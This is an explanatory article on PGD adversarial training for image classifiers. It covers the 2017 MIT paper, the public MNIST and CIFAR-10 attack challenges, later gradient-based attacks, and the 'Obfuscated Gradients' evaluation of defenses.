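# How PGD adversarial training held up against later attacks

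## The defense and what its authors claimed in 2017

PGD adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers harder to fool. Five researchers at MIT (Aleksander Mądry, Aleksandar Makelov, Ludwig Schmidt, Dimitris Tsipras and Adrian Vladu) proposed it in June 2017, when attackers were breaking new defenses about as fast as they were published. The method trains a neural network on altered images instead of the originals. A search procedure called projected gradient descent (PGD) generates new alterations throughout training, each targeting the network in its current state.

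### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made a photograph's pixels differ by amounts too small to see, which caused GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to classify it differently.

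Whether a network resists such changes depends on the threat model, which states what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) let the attacker change every pixel independently by at most ε. This is called an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε, because the ℓ∞ norm measures a change by its largest single component. For MNIST, a standard dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits, they set ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so a pixel could change by almost a third of its range. For CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour pictures in ten classes, they set ε = 8. *CIFAR10 challenge*, the instructions for people who wanted to attack the network, places this value on the usual 0 to 255 scale, so a pixel could change by about 3% of its range.

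The size of ε, the most an attacker may change each pixel, matters a great deal. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had earlier reported 70% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.7. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that this can't be right, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The most demanding tests Mądry and colleagues ran were white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the network's weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and must work from another network or from the target's outputs.

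Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. Ideally, it would be the share that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change. Any real attack tries only a few of those changes, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, and moving every value by up to 8 whole units gives as many as 17³⁰⁷² different images, a number with about 3,780 digits. If an attack finds one that the network misclassifies, the network is not robust on the original image, and anyone can confirm this by running the network once. If the attack finds none, there may be none to find, or the attack may be too weak to find them.

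Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, can prove robustness by computing a larger, simpler region that contains every network state the allowed changes could produce, then bounding the worst loss over that region. If even the worst point gets the right label, no attack within the threat model can succeed. The method can raise false alarms, because the region also contains states that no allowed image produces. Mądry and colleagues computed no such bounds and measured robustness only with attacks they chose. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a tutorial chapter that compares the two approaches, still favours training on attacks in practice, because the resulting networks do better both on clean images and against the best known attacks.

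### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average. Over n training images, this gives:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\ L(\theta,\ x_i+\delta_i,\ y_i)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, xᵢ for the i-th image, yᵢ for its correct label, δᵢ for a change to that image from the set 𝒮 of allowed changes, and L for the loss. The paper takes the average over the whole distribution that the images come from. The goal is to choose the weights that make the average loss as small as possible after every image has undergone the allowed change that raises its loss the most. The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker chooses the changes after the weights are set and can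 see those weights. Solving the inner problem means attacking a given network, and solving the outer one means training a network that withstands the attack.

The formula was not new. Abraham Wald had studied problems of this form in statistics from 1939 on. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018), the version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR, credits three groups with applying the formula to adversarial examples in 2015. Those groups mostly approximated the inner maximum with a single step. The 2017 paper's contribution was to try to find the inner maximum more accurately and to argue that one can get close to it in practice.

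The objective is appealing because a value close to zero would mean that no allowed change, or almost none, fools the network. The maximum covers every allowed change, but a search for it may stop at a lower peak, so a small measured loss does not guarantee that the network is robust.

Adversarial training requires the gradient of a maximum, the loss under the worst change to each image. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, allows this gradient to be computed by finding the worst change, holding it fixed, and taking the ordinary gradient with respect to the weights. In practice, this means attacking every image in a batch and then doing a normal training update on the altered images. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but the loss of these networks is not smooth and the attack only approximates the maximum. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial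 Attacks" acknowledged this and relied on the observation that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

### One step or many

The cheapest way to approximate the inner maximum is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

For each pixel, the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every pixel the full distance ε that way. In its inventors' tests, one network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. But the gradient describes the loss only near the original image, and after a jump of size ε the best direction may be different. Carlini and Wagner (2016) remarked in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that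 FGSM is designed for speed, not for the best possible attack, and that a version by Kurakin and colleagues with several smaller steps gave better results.

PGD is essentially that multi-step version:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

At each step, the attack computes the gradient at the current image xᵗ and moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. Π then returns any pixel that has left the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. (The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.) Mądry and colleagues started each run from a random point inside the allowed range. FGSM takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

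With ε = 8, a CIFAR-10 pixel with value 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If PGD's random start puts it at 117 and the gradient points upward at all seven steps of size 2, the pixel goes to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth step would take it to 129, so the projection cuts it back to 128, and the seventh step leaves it there. FGSM would have moved the pixel from 120 to 128 in one step. The two attacks can give different results when the gradient changes sign along the way, because PGD can then reverse the pixel's direction, while FGSM has already taken its only step. Seven steps of 2 also move a pixel by at most 14, so one that starts at 112 gets no further than 126.

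For training, the difference between the attacks turned out to be decisive. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each result with full knowledge of its weights:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 7-step PGD | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
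| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network (middle row) was more accurate on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones, yet PGD fooled it on every test image. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" attributes this to the restricted set of examples FGSM produces, which the network can learn to recognise without becoming robust to anything else. Someone who tested this network only with FGSM would have reported 95.1% robust accuracy when the true figure was zero. The problem is milder at small ε, because the loss is then often close to linear within the allowed range and one step works nearly as well as many.

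### The networks and their scores

The small MNIST network had two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, each followed by a pooling layer, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. After ordinary training, it classified 99.2% of clean test digits correctly, and FGSM reduced that to 6.4%. Adversarial training on MNIST used ε = 0.3 and 40 PGD steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, it used ε = 8 and seven steps of 2, with a residual network (a standard design with shortcut connections between layers) ten times wider than the original.

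Larger networks did better with PGD training. On CIFAR-10, the wide network had 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 87.3% on clean images, compared with 43.7% and 79.4% for the narrower one. Very small MNIST networks trained with PGD predicted the same digit for every image, although ordinary training worked on them. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" explains the effect of size geometrically, by arguing that a boundary that has to stay outside a box around each image is more complicated than one that only has to separate the images.

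The method also lengthens training, because each PGD step needs an extra forward and backward pass through the network. With k steps, training takes k + 1 times as long. By that rule, the CIFAR-10 set-up takes eight times as long as ordinary training, and the MNIST set-up takes 41 times as long.

The robust MNIST network scored 98.8% on clean images. A single 40-step PGD run lowered that to 93.2%, and a single 100-step run to 91.8%. Accuracy fell further with random restarts, which repeat the attack from new random starting points and keep any success. It dropped to 90.4% with 20 restarts of the 40-step attack and to 89.3% with 20 restarts of the 100-step attack, the lowest figure the paper reports for this network. Versions of PGD with a loss function from Carlini and Wagner did less damage in a single run (93.9% at the lowest). Each figure is an upper bound on the network's accuracy against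 the strongest possible attack. The measured accuracy kept falling as the attacks used more computation, and nothing in these results suggests that 89.3% was the minimum.

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under seven-step PGD, the attack used in training, and to 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The paper's own attacks were weaker without access to the weights, and the lowest accuracies under those attacks were 95.4% on MNIST and 64.2% on CIFAR-10.

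Mądry and colleagues report that both networks reached 100% accuracy against PGD on their training images. So the training procedure worked as intended, but much of the CIFAR-10 network's robustness did not carry over to new images.

The MNIST network was small enough for its authors to inspect. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. These filters acted as thresholds, outputting zero for any pixel below a certain brightness. If an attacker raises a black pixel to 0.3 and the threshold is higher, the first layer removes the change. Thresholding suits images that are mostly black or white, and the network learned it during training. When the authors built similar filters by hand and skipped adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

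The trick may also be narrow. In the final revision of the paper, Mądry and colleagues report that MNIST accuracy drops sharply once ε goes slightly above 0.3, possibly because the thresholds fit that exact value, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 declines more smoothly. (In the same revision they corrected their earlier reading of attacks that limit the overall size of a change, the ℓ2 norm.)

### The first-order conjecture

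All of this depends on PGD being a good attack. The authors conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, will find significantly higher loss than PGD does. If so, a network that withstands PGD withstands all first-order attacks, which they said included every approach then in use.

Their main evidence came from restarting PGD about 100,000 times on each of five images per dataset. The loss rose quickly, levelled off, and ended at similar values across restarts, with no extreme outliers. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed range, so PGD was finding many separate peaks of about the same height. These peaks were much lower on the PGD-trained networks than on ordinary ones. The authors also cited the other attacks they had tried, none of which beat the strongest PGD runs.

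This is decent evidence that more restarts of PGD would not raise the loss by much. It is weaker evidence about other gradient attacks, because the search used PGD and would have missed high peaks that PGD rarely reaches from a random start. The evidence also comes from only ten images. Small differences in loss can still affect accuracy, which fell by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points on MNIST with 20 restarts. If an image is close to the network's decision boundary, a slightly higher peak is enough to change its classification.

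Mądry and his coauthors recognized the main gap, writing that their experiments did not rule out isolated peaks with much higher loss and showed only that first-order methods seem to have a hard time finding them. They compared this to cryptography, where a system only has to hold against attackers with limited computing power. In a 2017 talk, *Adversarial Robustness via Optimization Lens*, Mądry said the "key caveat" was that the group had checked the reliability of its attacks only from the first-order perspective, and that much better attacks could exist.

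Some of their language was bolder. They ended the paper's introduction by suggesting that secure neural networks are "within reach", and in the abstract of the final revision they described a guarantee that would protect against "any adversary". That phrase would fit an exact solution to the min-max objective better than it fits the two trained networks. In the ICLR abstract, they used the more careful phrase "a well-defined class of adversaries".

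The authors were fairly measured about their networks. They called the MNIST network very robust to large ℓ∞ perturbations. They called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory", which seems right, since an attacker could fool that network on more than half of the test images. They did not claim to have proved either figure, and they left broader notions of image similarity to future work. They also released their code and asked other researchers to attack the networks; one of Mądry's last slides reads "Break our model, because we couldn't".

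## The public attack challenges on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues invited the public to attack their networks in two contests, opening one for MNIST in June 2017 and one for CIFAR-10 in July. They published the training code and architecture of each network but kept the weights and random seed secret, so attackers could train similar networks but could not compute gradients on the target. They also published a SHA-256 hash of each weight file, which is a short string computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. After the weights were released, anyone could use the hash to check that the lab had not swapped in a stronger network during the contest.

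Each entry was a file of the 10,000 test images, perturbed by at most ε per pixel. Contestants emailed the file to the lab, which checked that it respected the limit, ran the secret network on it and replied with the network's accuracy and its prediction for every image. The entry with the lowest accuracy won, and each image counted for 0.01 percentage points. Contestants could use unlimited computation, and they could try many attacks on each image and submit the best result. While the weights were secret, though, they could test their candidates only on stand-in networks or by sending in another entry.

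The lab had planned to reveal the weights after about two months but extended both deadlines. It released the MNIST weights on 19 October 2017 and started a leaderboard for white-box attacks in November. It did the same for CIFAR-10 on 10 December. The MNIST challenge accepted entries until 3 May 2022.

### Attacks without the weights

The lab started both leaderboards with standard attacks. On MNIST, the best of these left the secret network with 96.08% accuracy. Florian Tramèr, one of the first contestants, lowered that to 94.36% within a day and to 93.54% a week later, when he ran PGD against three separately trained copies of the robust network. Using several copies seems to have helped, since PGD against only the lab's public robust network left accuracy at 97.79%. That was the weakest attack in the table, probably because its perturbations exploited quirks of that one network.

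The best black-box entry on MNIST was AdvGAN, which left accuracy at 92.76% in September 2017. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, 2019) describes it as producing the perturbations with a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to generate images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. On CIFAR-10, no outsider beat the lab's own initial entry, a PGD attack on the public robust network, which left accuracy at 63.39%.

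These figures made the networks look stronger than they were. All the black-box entries relied on transfer, in which contestants made their examples on another network. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly instead queried the released networks, using only the loss for each image they tried and ignoring the weights. Their attack, SignHunter, begins with a guess about whether each pixel should go up or down. It flips the guess for all pixels, then for each half of them, then for each quarter and so on, and keeps a flip only if the loss does not fall. With up to 5,000 queries per image, the attack reduced accuracy to 91.47% on MNIST and 47.16% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 accuracy is 16 points lower than under the best transfer attack and almost the same as under a single white-box PGD run. Most of the apparent benefit of secret weights on CIFAR-10 therefore came from attackers being unable to query the network.

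### Attacks with the weights

Once contestants had the weights, they could compute exact gradients and check each example before submitting it. Three groups that took the lead published detailed accounts of their methods. *Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) changed how PGD treats a batch of images. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) changed the loss, and *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) changed the starting points.

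| Attack | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One PGD run | 92.52% | 47.04% |
| PGD with random restarts | 89.62% | 45.21% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack (2018) | 88.79% | 44.71% |
| MultiTargeted (2019) | 88.36% | 44.03% |
| PGD with Output Diversified Initialization (2020) | 88.13% | 43.99% |

The PGD attacks in the top two rows used 100 steps on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10. Those in the second row also used restarts, 50 on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the restarts alone reduced the number of correctly classified images by 290 out of 10,000. Later attacks reduced it by another 162 over nearly four years, ending with the leaderboard's last record, an entry called Guided Local Attack, which lowered accuracy to 88.00% in August 2021. On CIFAR-10, restarts reduced the number by 183, and better attacks up to early 2020 reduced it by another 122.

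Plain PGD perturbs each image on its own. The Distributionally Adversarial Attack works on batches of 100 to 200 images, and in its best version, each image's step also depends on the others. The step adds the loss gradients of similar images in the batch and a term that pushes similar images apart. This is meant to move the whole set of images away from the original data and so raise the average loss further. With 50 restarts of 200 steps on MNIST, Zheng and colleagues reduced the network's accuracy to 88.79%, compared with 89.49% for plain PGD with the same settings. The method hardly helped on CIFAR-10, where a single run of 100 steps reduced accuracy to 44.98%, compared with 45.09% for PGD, a difference of 11 images.

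Zheng and colleagues called their attack the first and only first-order ℓ∞ attack to outperform PGD, but the MNIST leaderboard contradicts this. Three months earlier, in May 2018, Samarth Gupta had lowered the model's accuracy to 88.85% with an entry titled as a first-order attack on a well-chosen target label.

### MultiTargeted: one run per wrong class

Choosing a target label is also the idea behind MultiTargeted. A classifier computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. An attack succeeds as soon as any wrong class overtakes the correct one. A common loss for PGD, the margin loss, compares the correct class y with whichever wrong class is currently ahead:

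$$\max_{i\neq y} z_i(x') - z_y(x')$$

Here zᵢ(x′) is the score of class i on the perturbed image x′. PGD can fail when the leading wrong class cannot overtake the correct one within the allowed range, because it keeps raising that class's score and misses another class that could.

Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier that has one input and three classes. An attacker may change the input by any δ between −1 and 1. The score of class 1 minus the score of the correct class is −1 + 0.8δ, and for class 2 it is −1 − 1.2δ. If PGD starts at a positive δ, class 1 scores higher than class 2, so the attack moves to δ = 1, where class 1 is still 0.2 below the correct class. If it starts at a negative δ, it moves to δ = −1, where class 2 scores 0.2 above the correct class and the attack succeeds. Each random start therefore has a 50% chance of success, and two starts have a 75%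 chance.

MultiTargeted removes the luck by running PGD separately for each wrong class t, with the loss

$$z_t(x') - z_y(x')$$

and keeping any success. In the example, two runs always suffice. With the ten classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, one round takes nine runs. For the leaderboard, Gowal and colleagues added a tenth run with the ordinary margin loss.

Gowal and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier, one run per wrong class always finds the best attack. Adversarially trained deep networks can be nearly linear within the small range that an attacker may use. To check this, they compared gradients at random points around ten test images. The gradients of the robust CIFAR-10 networks varied little in direction, as they would in a nearly linear network, while those of the MNIST network varied much more.

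The attack results fit that difference. On CIFAR-10, 180 restarts of 1,000-step PGD reduced the model's accuracy to 44.51%, and MultiTargeted reduced it to 44.05% with the same number of steps. On MNIST, plain PGD did better than MultiTargeted and reduced accuracy to 88.21%. That would have put it first on the leaderboard at the time, although it took 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps. Some of the improvement came from careful tuning. With the original 50 restarts of 100 steps, better settings lowered MNIST accuracy from 89.62% to 89.03%.

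### Output Diversified Initialization: better starting points

Random restarts help only if the runs end at different points. PGD normally starts from random pixel changes, but adversarial training trains a network to give nearly the same output for all such changes. Starting points with different pixels can therefore produce almost identical outputs, and the runs tend to reach the same local maxima of the loss.

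Output Diversified Initialization spreads out the starting points in the network's scores. For each restart, the attacker picks a random point in the allowed range and draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class. The attacker then takes a few steps that raise the weighted sum of the class scores:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{k} + \eta\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\, w^{\top} z(x^{k})\big)\Big)$$

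Here w is the list of weights, z(xᵏ) is the list of scores, η is the step size and Π is the same projection as in PGD. These steps push the scores in an arbitrary direction, for example towards "ship" and away from "frog", whether or not that causes a mistake. Ordinary PGD then starts from the resulting point. Two steps of size ε are usually enough.

Tashiro, Song and Ermon measured the effect of their new initialization on a robust CIFAR-10 network in their later conference paper, *Diversity Can Be Transferred*. The average distance between the scores at two starting points was 6.41 with the new method and 0.38 with ordinary random starts. On the challenge network, 20 restarts of 20-step PGD reduced accuracy to 46.06% with ordinary starts, and to 44.45% when two of the 20 steps were used for the new initialization. The tuned version reduced accuracy to 44.00%, averaged over three trials,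 with about 3,000 steps per image, while MultiTargeted had used 180,000 for almost the same result.

On MNIST, the same comparison gave a gain of only 0.1 points. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that the method helps more on highly non-linear networks, and that the CIFAR-10 network is probably the more non-linear of the two. That explanation fits poorly with Gowal and colleagues' measurements, at least within the range open to an attacker. Misleading gradients on the MNIST network may explain the small gain better. Tashiro and colleagues themselves propose this explanation for the weak results of a different attack on that network.

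### The first-order conjecture after the contests

The three published attacks use only gradients, so they test the first-order conjecture. The test is somewhat indirect because the conjecture is about loss and the leaderboards recorded accuracy. Even so, the claim that a network robust to PGD is robust to every first-order attack is false if taken literally. On CIFAR-10, a better gradient attack succeeded on at least 122 test images where ten restarts of PGD had failed.

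The size of the gap is more favorable to the conjecture. The best of the three attacks lowered accuracy by 4.4 points more than a single PGD run on MNIST and 3.1 points more on CIFAR-10. It beat PGD with restarts by 1.5 and 1.2 points. Neither network's accuracy collapsed the way the FGSM-trained network's had under PGD.

On MNIST, plain PGD closes most of the remaining gap if given enough computation. Gowal and colleagues reached 88.21% with it, 21 images short of the final record. On CIFAR-10, extra restarts stopped helping at around 44.5%, while better starting points reached 44.0% with far less computation. This weakens the original evidence for the conjecture, which was that PGD restarts reached similar loss values. On CIFAR-10, the values were probably similar partly because the restarts all began with much the same network outputs.

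Whether these results refute the conjecture also depends on what counts as PGD, because MultiTargeted and Output Diversified Initialization are both PGD with one component changed. The conjecture was arguably wrong in its strict form but a good approximation for these two networks, provided the PGD attack is well tuned and has many restarts.

There is also some evidence that few breakable images remained. Gowal and colleagues combined their plain PGD, MultiTargeted and mixed attacks, counting an image as broken if any of the three fooled the network. This broke only three more images than the best single attack on MNIST, and no more on CIFAR-10. But closely related attacks can miss the same images, so 88.00% and 43.99% are still only upper bounds on robust accuracy. The MNIST leaderboard did include Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and it left accuracy at 88.25%.

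### One network per dataset

Each contest tested a single set of weights, so its result alone is weak evidence about other networks trained the same way. For MNIST, at least, retraining seems to make little difference. The attack by Zheng and colleagues left the secret network with 88.79% accuracy and the public one with 88.7%.

Zheng and colleagues also used PGD adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing, with ε = 0.2. The network's accuracy was 68.54% under PGD with ten restarts and 65.70% under their own attack. This gap of 2.8 points is about four times the gap they found on MNIST, so PGD can overstate robustness by more than the contests suggested.

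The gap can be much larger for other defenses. Tashiro and colleagues tested six of them on CIFAR-10, using 20 restarts of PGD with and without their initialization. The initialization lowered accuracy by about two percentage points for two faster variants of adversarial training, and from 56.49% to 39.52% for a defense called feature scattering. Judged by ordinary PGD alone, feature scattering would have ranked well above the 2017 network, although it was weaker.

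The contests also fixed ε at the value used in training. When Zheng and colleagues doubled it to 16 on CIFAR-10, a single PGD run reduced the model's accuracy to 14.59%.

Leaderboard scores are also hard to compare with scores reported elsewhere, because contestants tuned their attacks to one target for years. Gowal and colleagues found that the usual PGD settings were suboptimal on every network they had tested over the previous year. A new defense that scores 50% under standard PGD may look better than a network that contestants have reduced to 44%, only because it has faced weaker attacks.

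## The 2018 "Obfuscated Gradients" study and the limits it named

A gradient attack can fail because a network has few adversarial examples, or because its gradients lead the attacker away from the ones it has, which researchers call gradient masking. The challenges could not fully rule out gradient masking, since almost every entry used gradients, either from the target itself or from a similar network.

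In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for gradient masking in nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, including PGD adversarial training. All nine papers argued for robustness against white-box attacks, but none offered a proof. One of the nine presented its method as a way to detect adversarial examples, not as a defense. They attacked each defense within its paper's threat model, so a successful attack would contradict the paper's claims. They ran between 100 and 10,000 steps of gradient descent, depending on how long an attack took to converge.

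Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients, Athalye and colleagues' term for gradient masking caused by how a defense is built. The new attacks broke six of these defenses completely and the seventh partially. PGD training was one of the two defenses without obfuscated gradients.

### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defense includes a step with no useful derivative. JPEG compression is an example. It rounds numbers, and a rounded number usually stays the same when the input changes slightly. The study's answer was Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense forwards to see what the network predicts, but swaps the troublesome step for a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Many defenses clean up an image with a function g and then pass it to an ordinary classifier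 f. Since the cleaned image looks much like the original, the attacker can treat g as if it changed nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}}\ \approx\ \nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker cleans the current image x̂, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and uses that gradient to change x̂. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack needs more steps. Using the approximation in the forward direction as well made the attack far weaker, and made it fail completely against one defense.

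Stochastic gradients come from defenses that act randomly, for instance by resizing each image by a random amount. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws, a technique called Expectation over Transformation. Against a defense that randomly switches off parts of the network, ten draws per step were enough.

Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defense runs a long loop of computations before classifying the image. The gradient passes back through every iteration and becomes extremely small or extremely large. The attacker can avoid this by writing the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only images that the loop doesn't change. The attacker then searches over z without differentiating through the loop.

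### The warning signs and the results

Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that a defense may be masking its gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no limit on the size of the change still fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- Raising the limit on the change does not raise the attack's success rate.

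Each sign suggests that an attack is failing because the attack is weak, rather than because the model is robust. For example, a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack that does worse must be using its extra information badly.

| Defense | What it does | Gradient problem | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
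| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distance to neighbors | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomly switches off parts of the network | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
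| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable ones | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on another network's adversarial examples | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |
| PGD adversarial training | Trains on PGD examples | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |

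Most of these figures are for ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.031 on a 0 to 1 scale, the usual ε = 8 for CIFAR-10. Cascade training was tested at only about half that size, and the input transformations and Defense-GAN were tested under ℓ2 limits. Defense-GAN was only partially broken, and its 55% probably overstates its robustness. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples that its image generator could produce exactly, which a perfect version of the defense would have passed through unchanged. The real version's search for a similar image is imperfect, and those imperfections happened to disrupt the attack.

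Athalye and colleagues believed that PGD training does not obfuscate gradients, and reported that their attacks sometimes succeeded but "do not invalidate the claims in the paper". They also noted that Mądry's group had already run tests for all five warning signs. Their attacks did not invalidate the claims made for cascade adversarial training either, but those claims were much weaker. Cascade training's accuracy was about 15% at ε = 0.015, compared with more than 70% for PGD training.

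"Obfuscated Gradients" is evidence that the network's robustness was real. Its three researchers broke most of the defenses they tested but found nothing wrong with this one beyond what Mądry's group had reported. The 47% accuracy they measured doesn't mean the network was stronger than people had thought, since Mądry's group had already measured slightly less and contestants later got lower still.

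The study's conclusion also applies only to the CIFAR-10 network, because the study tested each defense on the hardest dataset on which it was claimed to be robust. The MNIST network showed a mild form of one warning sign of obfuscated gradients. SignHunter, a query attack that doesn't use gradients, lowered its accuracy more than a single white-box PGD run did, although PGD with restarts lowered it further than either.

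### Thermometer encoding and other additions

Several of the broken defenses could be combined with PGD training, but thermometer encoding shows that such a combination can work very badly. The method replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, in which the k-th of l entries is 1 if the value is above k/l. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The inventors wanted to stop the network from responding to its input in a nearly linear way, which they saw as the cause of adversarial examples.

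Ordinary gradient descent does not work on such codes, so the inventors designed their own attack and used it for both training and testing. They reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training added. The 80% would have been far above the 2017 network's accuracy, but examples made on a standard adversarially trained network lowered it to 67%, so a black-box attack was more effective than the white-box one.

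Athalye and colleagues used BPDA, replacing the jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual slope when they computed gradients. Accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding alone and to 30% for the version with adversarial training. PGD training without the encoding had kept 47%, so adding the encoding made the network much less robust. This was probably because the network had trained against the inventors' weaker attack, without the examples that a stronger one finds. The FGSM-trained network of 2017 had failed in a similar way. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training did less damage, but it added no robustness either.

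In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), including Tsipras and Mądry, turned such failures into guidelines for testing defenses. The nine researchers mainly called for adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defense with full knowledge of how it works. They also recommended running at least one attack that uses no gradients and comparing its results with those of a gradient attack image by image, since it should succeed on very few images where the gradient attack fails. They warned that a network trained against an attack, as in PGD training, can overfit to it, so testing with the same attack is likely to overestimate the network's robustness. They presented their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and noted that some of the strongest known defenses, including PGD training, did not meet every item.

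By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with an adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses from leading conferences and brought every one well below its claimed performance. Mądry was again a coauthor. The attacks required no new techniques, and some of the original tests had failed for simple reasons. One defense, which trains several networks to disagree with each other, fell from 48% to 26% accuracy when the attackers tripled the step size. More steps, repeated runs and a second type of attack brought it to 0%.

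Two of the thirteen cases bear directly on PGD training:

- k-winners-take-all keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the network's predictions jump around under tiny changes. Its inventors claimed 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in combination with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random perturbations at each step and reduced this to 0.16%.
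- Mixup inference averages the network's predictions over blends of the input with other images. Its inventors reported about 57% under their adaptive attack, on top of a network that had 42.5% without the addition. A better attack left 43.9%, so almost all of the apparent gain disappeared.

Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations of adversarial training with other defenses were less robust than adversarial training alone. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses they studied. PGD training is easier to test because it adds no preprocessing, randomness or detector at test time, so a standard gradient attack already targets the whole defense.

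### Changes outside the trained range

Athalye and colleagues named two limits of PGD training. One was that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited robustness under other ways of measuring a change. They cited *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples* (2017), in which Sharma and Chen attacked the MNIST network without keeping to the contest's limit of 0.3 per pixel. The attack kept small both the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the sizes of the pixel changes) and the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). This favors large changes to a few pixels over small changes to many.

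Sharma and Chen generated adversarial examples on three ordinary networks and tested them on the robust one. At the best setting, the robust network classified 98.5% of the examples as the wrong digit chosen in advance, and 99.6% succeeded when any wrong digit counted. When any wrong digit counted, the changes had an average ℓ1 norm of 57.7, equivalent to turning about 58 of the image's 784 pixels from black to white. PGD also succeeded on 99.9% of images when it could change each pixel by up to 0.8, but its changes had an ℓ1 norm of 270.5.

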